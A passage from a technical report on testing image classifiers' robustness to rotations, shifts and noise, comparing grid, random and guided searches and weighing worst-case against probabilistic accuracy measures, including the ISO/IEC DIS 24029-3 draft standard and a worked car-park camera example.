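|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.8% → 88.0% | 89.8% → 89.3% | 92.2% → 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.1% → 65.7% | 70.4% → 68.3% | 75.9% → 74.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.9% → 33.6% | 38.2% → 36.0% | 49.3% → 48.0% |

The fine grid used almost ten times as many queries as the coarse one, but it lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points and left the order of the methods unchanged, so the coarse grid was good enough for comparing training methods. It is less satisfactory for estimating worst-case accuracy, since on CIFAR-100 at least 6% of the images that the first network got right on the coarse grid must fail on the fine one.

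The fine grid doesn't contain the coarse one. Ten evenly spaced shifts between −3 and 3 pixels leave out zero, so the fine grid never tests an unshifted image. Some images may therefore fail on the coarse grid but pass on the fine one, in which case counting failures on either grid would give a lower accuracy. A nested grid with nine values for each shift direction and 61 angles avoids this problem. Its 4,941 points include all 775 old ones, so accuracy can only stay the same or fall, and the tester can reuse the old results.

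A search given more steps may still miss failures that more starting points would find. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), increasing a gradient attack on pixels to 100 steps lowered a network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, which looks like convergence. An outside evaluator then ran 100 steps from each of 1,000 random starting points and got 52.9%. He used only 1,000 images, so the standard error is 1.6 points and part of the difference could be chance.

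Even a flat curve can be misleading. Imagine a model for which half of the images fail at 10% of settings, a tenth fail at 0.01% of settings, and the rest never fail. Random search would give the following results on average:

| Random draws per image | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.4% | 49.9% | 49.0% | 43.7% | 40.0% |

Accuracy falls by less than a percentage point between 100 and 1,000 draws, so a tester might well stop there, even though the true worst-case accuracy is 40%. A plateau shows that the search has run out of failures it finds easily, but rarer ones may remain.

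### A search that had not converged

*Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error* (Roy, Yoo and colleagues, October 2026) gives a clear example of unfinished searches from outside image testing. It simulates a neural operator, a network that predicts the solutions of physical equations. Part of the network's calculation runs on a simulated optical processor with 32 imperfections, such as a slightly misplaced mask, each within a stated tolerance. The imperfections play the role of transformation parameters, and the search is for the combination with the largest prediction error.

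They itemised the search budget for each model:

| Part of the search | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Random corners, with every parameter at one end of its range | 200 |
| Differential evolution, 3 runs | 9,984 |
| Changing one parameter of a corner at a time | 1,024 |
| Gradient search, 8 starts | 248 |
| CMA-ES, 4 runs | 4,800 |
| Total | 16,256 |

Differential evolution makes new candidates by combining existing ones. CMA-ES draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and moves the distribution towards the best of them. Both were still improving when their budgets ended, and CMA-ES had reached only 73% to 90% of the largest error any method found. Roy and colleagues therefore treat their results as lower bounds on the maximum error, which correspond to upper bounds on accuracy. Gradient search failed on rotations, but it was the strongest single method on three of the four tasks for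 models trained with random imperfections, so it can work on some problems with few parameters.

The table also shows that the size of the search budget depends on how a query is defined. Each evaluation covers 64 test inputs, so the search needed about a million individual predictions. One gradient start began from the best of 1,000 random settings, and the total doesn't count those settings.

For all 120 models, the search found a setting with an error 1.06 to 2.71 times the largest among 1,000 random settings. Drawing more random settings helped little. When Roy and colleagues drew 100,000 for one model on each task, the largest error was 47% to 68% of the one found by search.

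A simplified version of their explanation shows why. Suppose that each of the 32 parameters $z_j$ lies between −1 and 1 and that their sum is added to the error. The maximum is 32 above the average, but it requires all 32 parameters to be at their worst together. In a random draw, most of the effects cancel, and the sum has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{32/3}$, or about 3.3. The largest of $N$ draws exceeds the average by roughly

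$$\sqrt{\tfrac{32}{3}}\,\sqrt{2\ln N},$$

which is 12 for 1,000 draws and 16 for 100,000. Roy and colleagues offer this only as intuition, because real errors don't simply add up.

The problem is much milder for one rotation and two shifts. If three parameters add up in this way, 775 random draws have a 54% chance of including one with all three in the worst tenth of their ranges. Such a draw has a sum of at least 2.4 out of a possible 3. A fog pattern depends on many random values, so it is closer to the 32-parameter case, or worse.

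Extrapolating from the random results didn't solve the problem either. Roy and colleagues fitted a standard distribution for extreme values to the largest 1% of the 100,000 errors. On one task, the fitted curve implied a maximum possible error of 21.6%, although the search had already found a setting with an error of 26.2%.

### Measuring a found worst case again

Choosing the worst of many noisy measurements exaggerates how bad the worst case is. Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 80% at each of 775 settings, and the tester measures each setting on 100 images, giving a standard error of 4 points. If the measurement errors were independent, the lowest of the 775 results would be around 67%. Testing every setting on the same 100 images reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

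Roy and colleagues choose the worst setting on 64 inputs and measure its error on the others, which avoids using the same inputs for both steps. A tester can likewise measure accuracy at the worst single setting by choosing the setting on one set of images and measuring accuracy on another.

For worst-case accuracy, new images can't refute a deterministic classifier's failure on a particular image, so the tester only has to reproduce the failure from its saved transformation parameters. Held-out images are still useful when the tester has tuned the search, because the chosen settings may work better on the images used for tuning than on others.

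If a search uses one fixed random pattern, the setting it finds needs to be checked with other patterns. Roy and colleagues' simulation includes random manufacturing errors, and they ran the main search with one fixed set of them. With 20 fresh sets, the average error of the setting the search found still exceeded the largest of 200 random results in 116 of 120 models. A fog density that looks harmful with one cloud pattern needs the same check.

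### Comparing searches fairly

A fair comparison gives each search the same number of queries, as Isaku and colleagues did for PROBE and random search. It also uses the same images, range, padding and interpolation. On 24 models, Roy and colleagues gave random sampling the same 16,256 evaluations as the search, and the error found by the search was still 1.21 to 2.26 times as large. When they compared the search with random corners, where every parameter is at one end of its range, the ratio was 1.00 to 1.90, and the two errors were within 10% of each other in 8 models. The advantage of a guided search therefore depends on which simple method it is compared with. For rotations and shifts, a sensible baseline would include the ends of the ranges as well as uniform draws.

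Which search method does better can also depend on the budget. *BFORE* (2026), a paper on brightening dark photographs, compares guided and random search for the best enhancement settings on 15 pictures. At 50 evaluations, the two methods had the same average score, and guided search won on only 5 pictures. At 128 evaluations, it won on 12. Results reported at a single budget could therefore suggest either that guidance helps or that it doesn't, depending on the budget chosen.

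Random search is a useful check on guided search too. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends trying at least 10,000 random changes per image and confirming that they succeed less often than attacks that use the network's internals. This advice concerns pixel noise, but the check is also useful for rotations and shifts, where ten random draws were enough to show that Engstrom and colleagues' gradient search was weak.

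"Seeds" can refer to repeated searches or repeated training runs, which measure different kinds of variation. Yang and colleagues trained each kind of network five times. For standard networks on SVHN, the average grid accuracy was 18.9% with a standard error of 1.3 points, which implies that individual networks typically differed from the average by almost 3 points. A 3-point gap between two individual networks is therefore weak evidence that one training method is better.

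When a random search is repeated on the same network, the spread between runs shows how much the result depends on chance. Counting an image as a failure if it fails in any run gives a tighter bound on the worst case, but the search budget is then the total for all runs. Repeating the search does not account for the choice of test images, so the result also needs a confidence interval based on the number of images.

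### When to stop

*AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses cost to decide when to stop labelling a pool of images, where a person has to label each image to find out whether the model was wrong. If a label costs $c$ and finding an error is worth $v$, another label is worthwhile only if its chance of revealing an error exceeds $c/v$. At $1 per label and $20 per error, that threshold is 5%.

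AdaStop sends the images to the labeller in order of the model's uncertainty, measured as $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to label $i$. It stops when the share of errors among the last 20 labels falls below $c/v$. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, it stopped after 2,348 labels and found 945 of the model's 1,196 errors.

This is a reasonable result for saving labelling costs, but it left 251 errors unfound, about 3% of the unlabelled images. One error in 20 is exactly 5%, so the search stops below 5% only after 20 correct answers in a row. A 1% threshold requires the same, which explains why the two thresholds gave identical results. Shen, Huang and colleagues instead attribute this to sharp drops in the error rate. Even if the 20 images had been a random sample of a fixed size, they would support only an error rate below 14%.

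More cautious stopping rules found more errors. Waiting for 100 correct answers in a row found 98.8% of the errors but needed 56% of the labels. The method relies on errors becoming rarer as testing goes on. When the images came in random order, it stopped after using about 1% of the labels and had found about 1% of the errors.

A transformed image usually keeps its original label, so an extra query in a transformation test needs computation but no new labeling. A tester can set the budget beforehand from the smallest failure fraction worth detecting, using the formula given earlier for random draws. When measuring worst-case accuracy, the tester can safely stop testing an image after its first failure. But ending the whole search because failures have become rare leaves the remaining images untested at the settings that might break them.

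### What the published tests report

Engstrom and colleagues give the range, the grid, the number and size of gradient steps, the padding and the interpolation, which is enough to repeat the tests. Their result tables have no confidence intervals or repeated runs, and they use only one worst-of-k budget, ten draws.

Yang and colleagues also report standard errors from five training runs, training times and results on the finer grid. However, they chose the strength of their penalty by its grid accuracy on the test images, which probably overstates the grid accuracy of networks trained with it a little. The effect may be small, because they found that a wide range of strengths worked well. Neither paper counts how many failing images no longer fit their label after being transformed, but Yang and colleagues suggest limiting the range to angles at which people still label pictures about as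 quickly as before.

Wang and colleagues report both queries and seconds per image for the guided search GeoRobust. Isaku and colleagues give the full budget and number of runs for PROBE, another guided search, but don't say how they picked the random candidates.

A complete report fits into a short table. The example below reports an invented test of rotation alone, in which each grid includes every angle in the previous one.

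| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and images | One photograph classifier with deterministic output; 2,000 randomly chosen test images; 90.0% right when unaltered |
| Range | Rotation about the centre, −30° to 30° |
| Distribution | Uniform, for coverage; no data from real cameras |
| Padding and interpolation | Black corners; bilinear; values rounded to whole numbers; no compression |
| Methods | Grid with steps of 2°, 1°, 0.5° and 0.25°; random search as baseline |
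| Seeds | One trained network; five random-search runs |
| Tuning and early stopping | None |
| Queries per image | 241 for the finest grid, 1,205 for the five random runs |
| Total queries | 2,892,000 |
| Average-case accuracy | 84.1% (95% interval 82.8% to 85.4%) |
| Grid accuracy at 31, 61, 121 and 241 queries | 62.0%, 60.4%, 59.7%, 59.5% |
| Random-search accuracy at the same budgets, mean of five runs | 63.8%, 61.5%, 60.3%, 59.8% |
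| No failure in any search | 1,186 images, or 59.3% (95% interval 57.1% to 61.5%) |
| Invalid images | Reviewers checked 200 of the 814 failed images and found no valid failure for 4; correcting for this raises 59.3% to about 60.1% |
| Result | Estimated upper bound on worst-case accuracy: about 60%; no certificate |

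## Which method supports which robustness claim

In the invented test at the end of the previous section, one classifier had an average-case accuracy of 84.1% and a worst-case accuracy of at most about 60%. Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on the claim someone wants to make.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Model A beats model B on a common test | Results for both models on the same altered pictures, with an interval for the difference | Separate scores from searches of different strength |
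| Mean accuracy in use exceeds a threshold | Random draws from the operating distribution, with the lower confidence limit above the threshold | An average over preset severity levels |
| Failure probability is below a limit | Enough independent draws, or a rare-event method | High accuracy on a few thousand pictures |
| No failure exists in the range | A certificate, or a test of every possible setting | A search that found nothing |
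| The developers looked hard for faults | The search methods, the budget and a check of what the search can find | A low number of reported failures |

### Five claims and their evidence

A comparison between two models needs only the difference in their accuracy, so the test conditions don't have to match real use. The uncertainty in that difference depends on how often the models disagree. Suppose that on 1,000 altered pictures, only model A is right on 60 and only model B is right on 40. Model A leads by 2 percentage points, but the standard error of that lead is about $\sqrt{60+40}/1000$, or 1 point, so the lead is only slightly larger than chance could easily explain. Comparing worst-case accuracy is harder because the search may be weaker on one model than on the other. Certificates can settle the comparison if A's certified share is higher than the share of pictures on which the search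 found no failure for B. A then has the higher worst-case accuracy on those pictures, however weak the searches were.

To support a claim about mean accuracy in use, the tester should randomly sample both images and transformation parameters as they occur in practice. With 70 errors in 2,000 such samples, the measured accuracy is 96.5% and the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit is a little below 96%, which supports a claim of at least 95%.

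A developer who knows the operating distribution only roughly can sometimes still make the claim. Suppose at least 95% of cameras sit within 2° of level. If accuracy is at least 97% at every angle within 2° and at least 60% at every other angle in the range, mean accuracy is at least $0.95\times97\%+0.05\times60\%=95.15\%$. This calculation assumes that the tilt doesn't depend on what the camera sees. If the tilted cameras are in dark corners, their accuracy could be lower than 60%.

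A limit on the failure probability needs a unit as well as a distribution. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) explains that engineers count failures per hour for systems that run continuously and failures per demand for systems that respond to occasional demands, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. The tester has to convert a failure rate per picture into one of these units. Supporting a very low limit with the zero-failure bound also requires a very large sample, unless the tester uses importance sampling or splitting.

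A search can refute the claim that no failure exists by finding one valid failure, but it can't prove the claim. If a search tries a finite number of angles on a picture and the classifier is right at all of them, a second classifier could give the same answers everywhere except at one untried angle, where it is wrong. The search would get the same results from both classifiers, so those results can't show which one the tester has. The same is true of guided search, which chooses each query from the earlier answers, because identical answers would lead it to choose identical queries.

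Testing a model at only some of the transformation settings cannot prove that it is robust to all of them, but a certificate can. That proof covers only the images the tester certified, not the population they came from.

Developers whose search finds no failures can still claim that they searched thoroughly, and the reporting table in the previous section contains most of the evidence for that claim. They can add to this evidence by planting faults, a technique borrowed from software testing. The tester wraps the classifier in a short program that returns a wrong label within a small hidden block of transformation settings, which differs for each picture, and then runs the search. If each block covers 0.1% of the range of settings and the search finds 92 out of 100 blocks, it would probably find most real failures of that size too. This check can underestimate guided searches, which rely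 on the classifier's scores, because those scores don't change near a planted block as they might near a real failure.

### The case for measuring probability

Worst-case accuracy ignores how likely a failure is. One classifier might fail somewhere in the range on 40% of pictures, but on each of them at only 0.025% of the settings that occur in use. A rival might fail somewhere in the range on only 20% of pictures, but on each of them at 15% of those settings. The rival would have the higher worst-case accuracy, 80% against 60%, but would make 300 times as many errors in use. It would therefore be a much worse choice, unless an attacker controls the camera.

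Zhao argues that worst-case tests are often unnecessary in benign environments, where keeping the risk below an acceptable threshold is enough. *PRoA* argues that methods that consider only the worst case may be "unduly pessimistic" for realistic applications, and treats the worst case as the extreme end of a scale of tail probabilities.

Engineers already treat other components this way. They estimate how often brake hoses burst, add a second brake circuit and manage the remaining risk, rather than trying to prove that a hose can't burst. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken, for example when a camera system misreads a scene. It uses the usual definition of risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a car can be allowed to brake needlessly more often than to miss a pedestrian. Zhao adds that safety belongs to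 the whole system, including its backups and human supervision. Calculating the risk of the whole system requires each part's failure rate in use, which a worst-case accuracy of 60% doesn't provide.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, make a different argument, which concerns the cost of robustness. They propose a measure between the average and the worst case, quantile accuracy, which is the share of pictures that fail under no more than a fraction $\rho$ of random changes:

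$$Q_\rho=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{p(x)\le\rho\}\big].$$

The four pictures in the report's first table fail at 0%, 20%, 20% and 40% of angles, so their quantile accuracy at $\rho=20\%$ is 75%. At $\rho=0$, quantile accuracy equals worst-case accuracy, except that it doesn't count isolated failures with zero probability.

Robey and colleagues analyse a simple problem with two bell-shaped classes and noise drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. A classifier that has to withstand every noise vector in the ball loses some accuracy, and that loss doesn't disappear as $d$ grows. If the classifier may ignore a fixed fraction $\rho$ of the noise, however small, the loss shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{d}$. This is because noise does the most damage when it points straight at the boundary between the classes, and a random vector almost never does when $d$ is large. For a CIFAR-10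 picture, which has 3,072 values, 99% of the noise vectors push it towards the boundary by less than about 4% of the ball's radius, so ignoring the worst 1% removes nearly all of the difficulty.

This argument is much weaker for rotations and shifts. In a three-dimensional ball, the same 99% mark lies at 88% of the radius. If an angle and two shifts behave even roughly like this, a classifier that is allowed to fail on the worst 1% of settings still has to handle settings almost as damaging as the worst.

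### The case for the worst case

A failure probability is only as reliable as the distribution used to calculate it, and some researchers who work on probabilistic robustness concede that they rarely know that distribution. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* notes that earlier work expects the assessor to justify a distribution with evidence from the application, which it says is often infeasible. It proposes reporting the lowest average over a set of permitted distributions instead.

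If the set contains every possible distribution, this method gives the same results as the measures it was meant to soften. When all pictures must share one distribution, the most damaging choice puts all its weight on one parameter value, so the result is the accuracy at the worst single setting. When each picture may have its own distribution, the result is worst-case accuracy. The method is therefore useful only if the tester can exclude some distributions, as in the example where 95% of cameras are within 2° of level.

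The paper's experiments add pixel noise of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255. Of the CIFAR-10 pictures that one network classified correctly without noise, it still got 97% right under uniform noise, 76% under a damaging distribution learned by a second program, and none under a strong set of attacks. The 76% is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst distribution, because the program, like any search, can miss the worst case. The paper proves that letting the distribution depend on the picture can't raise the minimum accuracy, but the measured accuracy was 84% with such a distribution and 73% with one shared by all pictures. The program must therefore have missed the true minimum by at least 11 points in the first case.

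Rare failures also matter when a classifier runs for a long time. A classifier with 99.99% accuracy fails on 1 in 10,000 frames. If its camera records 30 frames a second, it processes 108,000 frames an hour and fails on about 11 of them.

Eleven failing frames are not necessarily eleven separate incidents, though, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same picture and tend to fail together.

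| Length of each run of failing frames | How often a run occurs |
|---|---|
| 1 frame | about 11 times an hour |
| 15 frames (half a second) | once every 83 minutes |
| 300 frames (ten seconds) | once every 28 hours |

Suppose a car loses track of a pedestrian only after three failing frames in a row. If frames failed independently, this would happen about once in nine million hours. If each failure lasted ten seconds, it would happen every 28 hours, and the car would lose track of the pedestrian for nearly all of those ten seconds. The failure rate per frame is the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell the two cases apart without testing on video.

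The same correlation weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. An hour of video contains 108,000 frames, but if the scene changes substantially only every ten seconds, it provides closer to 360 independent observations. The zero-failure bound on the failure rate is then about 0.8%, rather than the 0.003% obtained by treating every frame as independent.

Some conditions, such as a camera's tilt, stay the same for long periods. Suppose a classifier for a car park fails on 40% of pictures at tilts between 6° and 8° and on none at other angles, and that 4 cameras in every 1,000 are tilted by 7°. The failure rate over all cameras is 0.16%. But each camera's angle is set once, at installation, so the failures are concentrated at those four cameras, where the classifier gets 40% of pictures wrong until someone straightens them. It never fails at the other 996.

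For a condition like this, the developer should look at the accuracy at each angle, $a(\theta)$, and the share of cameras at that angle. A sensible claim might be that at least 99.9% of cameras have an accuracy of 95% or more. That claim is false for this classifier, even though its average accuracy is 99.84%. Four customers have cameras at the worst angle, where accuracy is 60%.

### How long a condition lasts

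The frame and camera examples suggest that the right measure depends largely on how often the parameter changes. If it takes a new value with every picture, and a single error does little harm, average accuracy describes what users experience. If the value stays fixed for days, each user experiences the accuracy $a(\theta)$ at their own value. If an adversary can choose the value for each picture, worst-case accuracy is the right measure.

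A company that doesn't know how its cameras are tilted can measure a few hundred of them, and it will usually find that very few are tilted by 30°. Advocates of worst-case tests sometimes overlook this and treat uncertainty about the distribution as total ignorance. Advocates of probabilistic tests are right that likelihood matters, but their usual average over independently altered pictures is the wrong probability for a camera that never moves, because its tilt is the same in every picture. The share of installations where the model fails is also a probability, and it describes the camera problem much better.

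### Whether training for one measure improves the other

Developers would have less need to choose between the two measures if training a model for one also improved the other. Robey and colleagues tested whether it does, using pixel noise. For each training picture, their method draws several random noise patterns and trains on the average loss over the worst fraction $\rho$ of them. With ten draws and $\rho=10\%$, the method trains on only the worst draw, which is the worst-of-10 training described earlier.

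| CIFAR-10 networks of Robey and colleagues | Unaltered | Random noise | Gradient attack | Quantile accuracy, $\rho=1\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.4% | 91.3% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| Training on gradient attacks | 84.4% | 84.2% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
| Training on the worst random draws | 93.8% | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |

Training on the worst random draws gave the best results under random noise and lost almost no accuracy on unaltered images, but it did not improve accuracy in the worst case. Robey and colleagues report that it beat every other method they tried by more than six points in quantile accuracy at $\rho=1\%$. The best of those methods reached 82.9%, so the lead is a little under six points.

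Zhang and colleagues repeated such comparisons on a much larger scale with PRBench, a benchmark that covers 229 trained models, 10 network designs and 7 datasets, again with pixel noise. It includes a hybrid method, AT-PR, which searches for the error surrounded by the widest region of other errors and trains on it. Zhao describes this as looking for the widest peak of the loss instead of the tallest. The table shows results for one network design on CIFAR-10. The two columns for random noise count only pictures that the network classifies correctly without noise. Noise of 3% means that each pixel value changes by up to 3% of its full range.

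| Training method | Unaltered | Random noise, up to 3% | Random noise, up to 12% | Carlini–Wagner attack | Seconds per training pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0.0% | 3 |
| One random draw | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.0% | 3 |
| Worst random draws | 89.9% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 0.0% | 61 |
| Gradient attacks | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 49.2% | 30 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 47.4% | 160 |

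Zhang and colleagues conclude that training against attacks also improves robustness to random noise, while training on random noise gives almost no protection against strong attacks. They cautiously suggest that developers may have little practical need for separate methods.

How much of a trade-off the improvement involves depends on which pictures one counts. Multiplying the columns gives the approximate share of all pictures that a network gets right under noise. For noise of up to 3%, this is about 93% after training on one random draw but only 84% after training on gradient attacks, because the second network misclassifies many more pictures even without noise. For noise of up to 12%, training on gradient attacks does better, with about 80% against 66%. Zhang and colleagues criticise Robey and colleagues' code for including pictures that the network misclassifies without noise, since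 a network that is reliably wrong isn't robust. Excluding those pictures is reasonable when measuring how often noise makes a right answer wrong, but a claim about accuracy in use has to include every picture.

PRBench also shows that a weak search can overstate robustness. After training on the worst random draws, the network in the table had 33% accuracy under 20 steps of a standard gradient attack, but 0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. PRBench's quantile accuracy figures are also rough, because they are based on 100 draws per picture. At $\rho=1\%$, a picture that fails under 3% of all noise patterns would still pass about one time in five.

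These findings carry over poorly to rotations and shifts. On handwritten digits, Engstrom and colleagues' network trained against worst-case pixel noise did even worse on the grid than the standard one. Training on random rotations and shifts greatly improved grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 but barely helped on ImageNet. In PRBench, training on random noise left accuracy under the strongest attacks near zero. A plausible reason for the difference between the CIFAR-10 and PRBench results is that random draws soon cover most of a range with three parameters but never come close to covering one with 3,072. A developer therefore has to measure both quantities again for each transformation. Weather patterns, with their many random values, may well behave more like pixel noise.

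### The draft standard from ISO

Several clauses of ISO's draft standard on statistical methods, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, correspond to claims in the table at the start of this section. The draft is dated 8 December 2025. In June 2026, ISO's page listed the vote on the draft as closed and the standard as still under development, so the text may change.

| Clause | What the developer measures | Claim it can support |
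|---|---|---|
| "Robustness assessment based on performance drops" | Fall in performance between expected and unexpected conditions | Mean accuracy in use, if the data represent that use |
| "Targeted assessment of the system's response to a perturbation" | Percentage of test instances that fail | Mean accuracy or a failure limit, depending on how the developer draws the instances |
| "Assessment through separability metrics" | Estimated smallest change that alters a decision | Comparison between models |
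| "Assessment through statistical reliability engineering" | Whether the probability of a violation is below a critical value | Failure probability below a limit |
| "Measuring adversarial robustness" | Misclassification rate under changes of limited size | The developers looked for faults |

All the clauses in the table, except those on separability metrics and adversarial robustness, require the developer to set and justify a threshold before the assessment. This is valuable because it stops developers from choosing the threshold after they have seen the result. Under "Verification and validation", the draft also requires developers to test disturbances separately and in meaningful combinations. Testing combinations is necessary for rotation and translation because many digits in Engstrom and colleagues' test failed only when both were applied.

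But the draft sets no sample size, required confidence level or search budget. The closest provision, under "Reachability", calls for a "sufficient number of sequences" and concerns systems that act in a sequence of steps. Under the clause on targeted assessment, a system counts as robust if its measured failure rate is below the threshold, so a developer can improve the chance of passing by testing less. If the threshold is 1% and a model's true failure rate is 2%, a test with 20 instances is passed only when none fails, which happens 67% of the time. The model passes 13% of the time with 100 instances and less than 1% of the time with 1,000.

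"Test instance" is also ambiguous. If an instance is one randomly altered picture, the standard ImageNet network of Engstrom and colleagues has a failure rate of 37%. If an instance is one original picture together with all its grid points, the failure rate is 69%. With a maximum allowed failure rate of 50%, the network would pass under the first definition but fail under the second.

For adversarial robustness, the draft lists the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which takes one step along the gradient, and Projected Gradient Descent, which takes many small ones. It allows other methods but mentions neither grid search nor random search. A developer who relied on these two gradient methods to test rotations could miss many failures, as Engstrom and colleagues' gradient search did. Developers can fill these gaps in their own documentation by requiring the upper confidence limit of the failure rate,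 not just the measured rate, to be below the threshold, and by fixing the number of draws and the search method at the same time.

### Searching first, then estimating

Search is good at finding where a model fails, and sampling is good at measuring how often. For the car park cameras, a tester could combine them as follows:

1. Write down the claim, the range, the highest acceptable failure rate and how often the parameter changes. Here the range is 30° of tilt either way, and each camera keeps its angle.
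2. Search the range. Trying 61 angles, 1° apart, on 500 pictures takes 30,500 queries. To isolate the effect of the tilt, the tester uses only pictures that the classifier gets right when level.
3. Group the failures into regions and ask people to check that the labels are still right. Here all the failures lie between 6° and 8°.
4. Find out how often each region occurs in use. The tester measures 1,000 installed cameras and finds 4 in that band.
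5. Measure the failure rate inside each region on new pictures. On 1,000 new pictures it is 40%, give or take 3 points.
6. Sample the rest of the operating distribution too, in case the search missed something. The tester takes 10,000 independent draws from it and sees no failures.

With $R_1,R_2,\dots$ for the regions, $R_0$ for everything outside them and $q_j$ for the failure rate inside $R_j$, the overall failure rate is

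$$p=\sum_{j\ge1}P(R_j)\,q_j+P(R_0)\,q_0.$$

The band contributes $0.4\%\times40\%$, or 0.16%. By the zero-failure bound, the rest of the range contributes at most about 0.03 percentage points.

Neither method would have done as well alone. In 1,000 ordinary draws from the operating distribution, the tester would have seen only 1.6 failures on average, with a one-in-five chance of seeing none. The search alone would have shown that accuracy falls to 60% near 7°, but not whether this affects 4 or 400 of every 1,000 cameras.

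Four of the 1,000 cameras fell in the band, which gives a 95% interval of 0.1% to 1.0% for the band's share. Its contribution could therefore range from 0.04% to 0.4%. Measuring more cameras would narrow this range, but running the classifier on more pictures would hardly help.

Zhao describes earlier work in which researchers divide the possible inputs into parts, estimate from data how often each part occurs, and combine these estimates with robustness measurements. He lists complete case studies, from the model's failure rate to a claim about the whole system, among the tasks still open. Fog and snow will probably be harder to handle than camera angles, because their failing regions have thousands of dimensions. A tester who finds one fog pattern that makes the model fail has no simple way to measure the probability of the failing region around it.

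The operator then has to decide whether the estimated failure rate is acceptable, given the harm a failure would cause. A car park may accept a barrier that stays closed for a few drivers a day, but the same failure rate would be far too high for a system that detects pedestrians. Knowing the region where failures occur also makes it easier to choose a repair. The operator could retrain the classifier on tilted pictures or level the cameras at four car parks.
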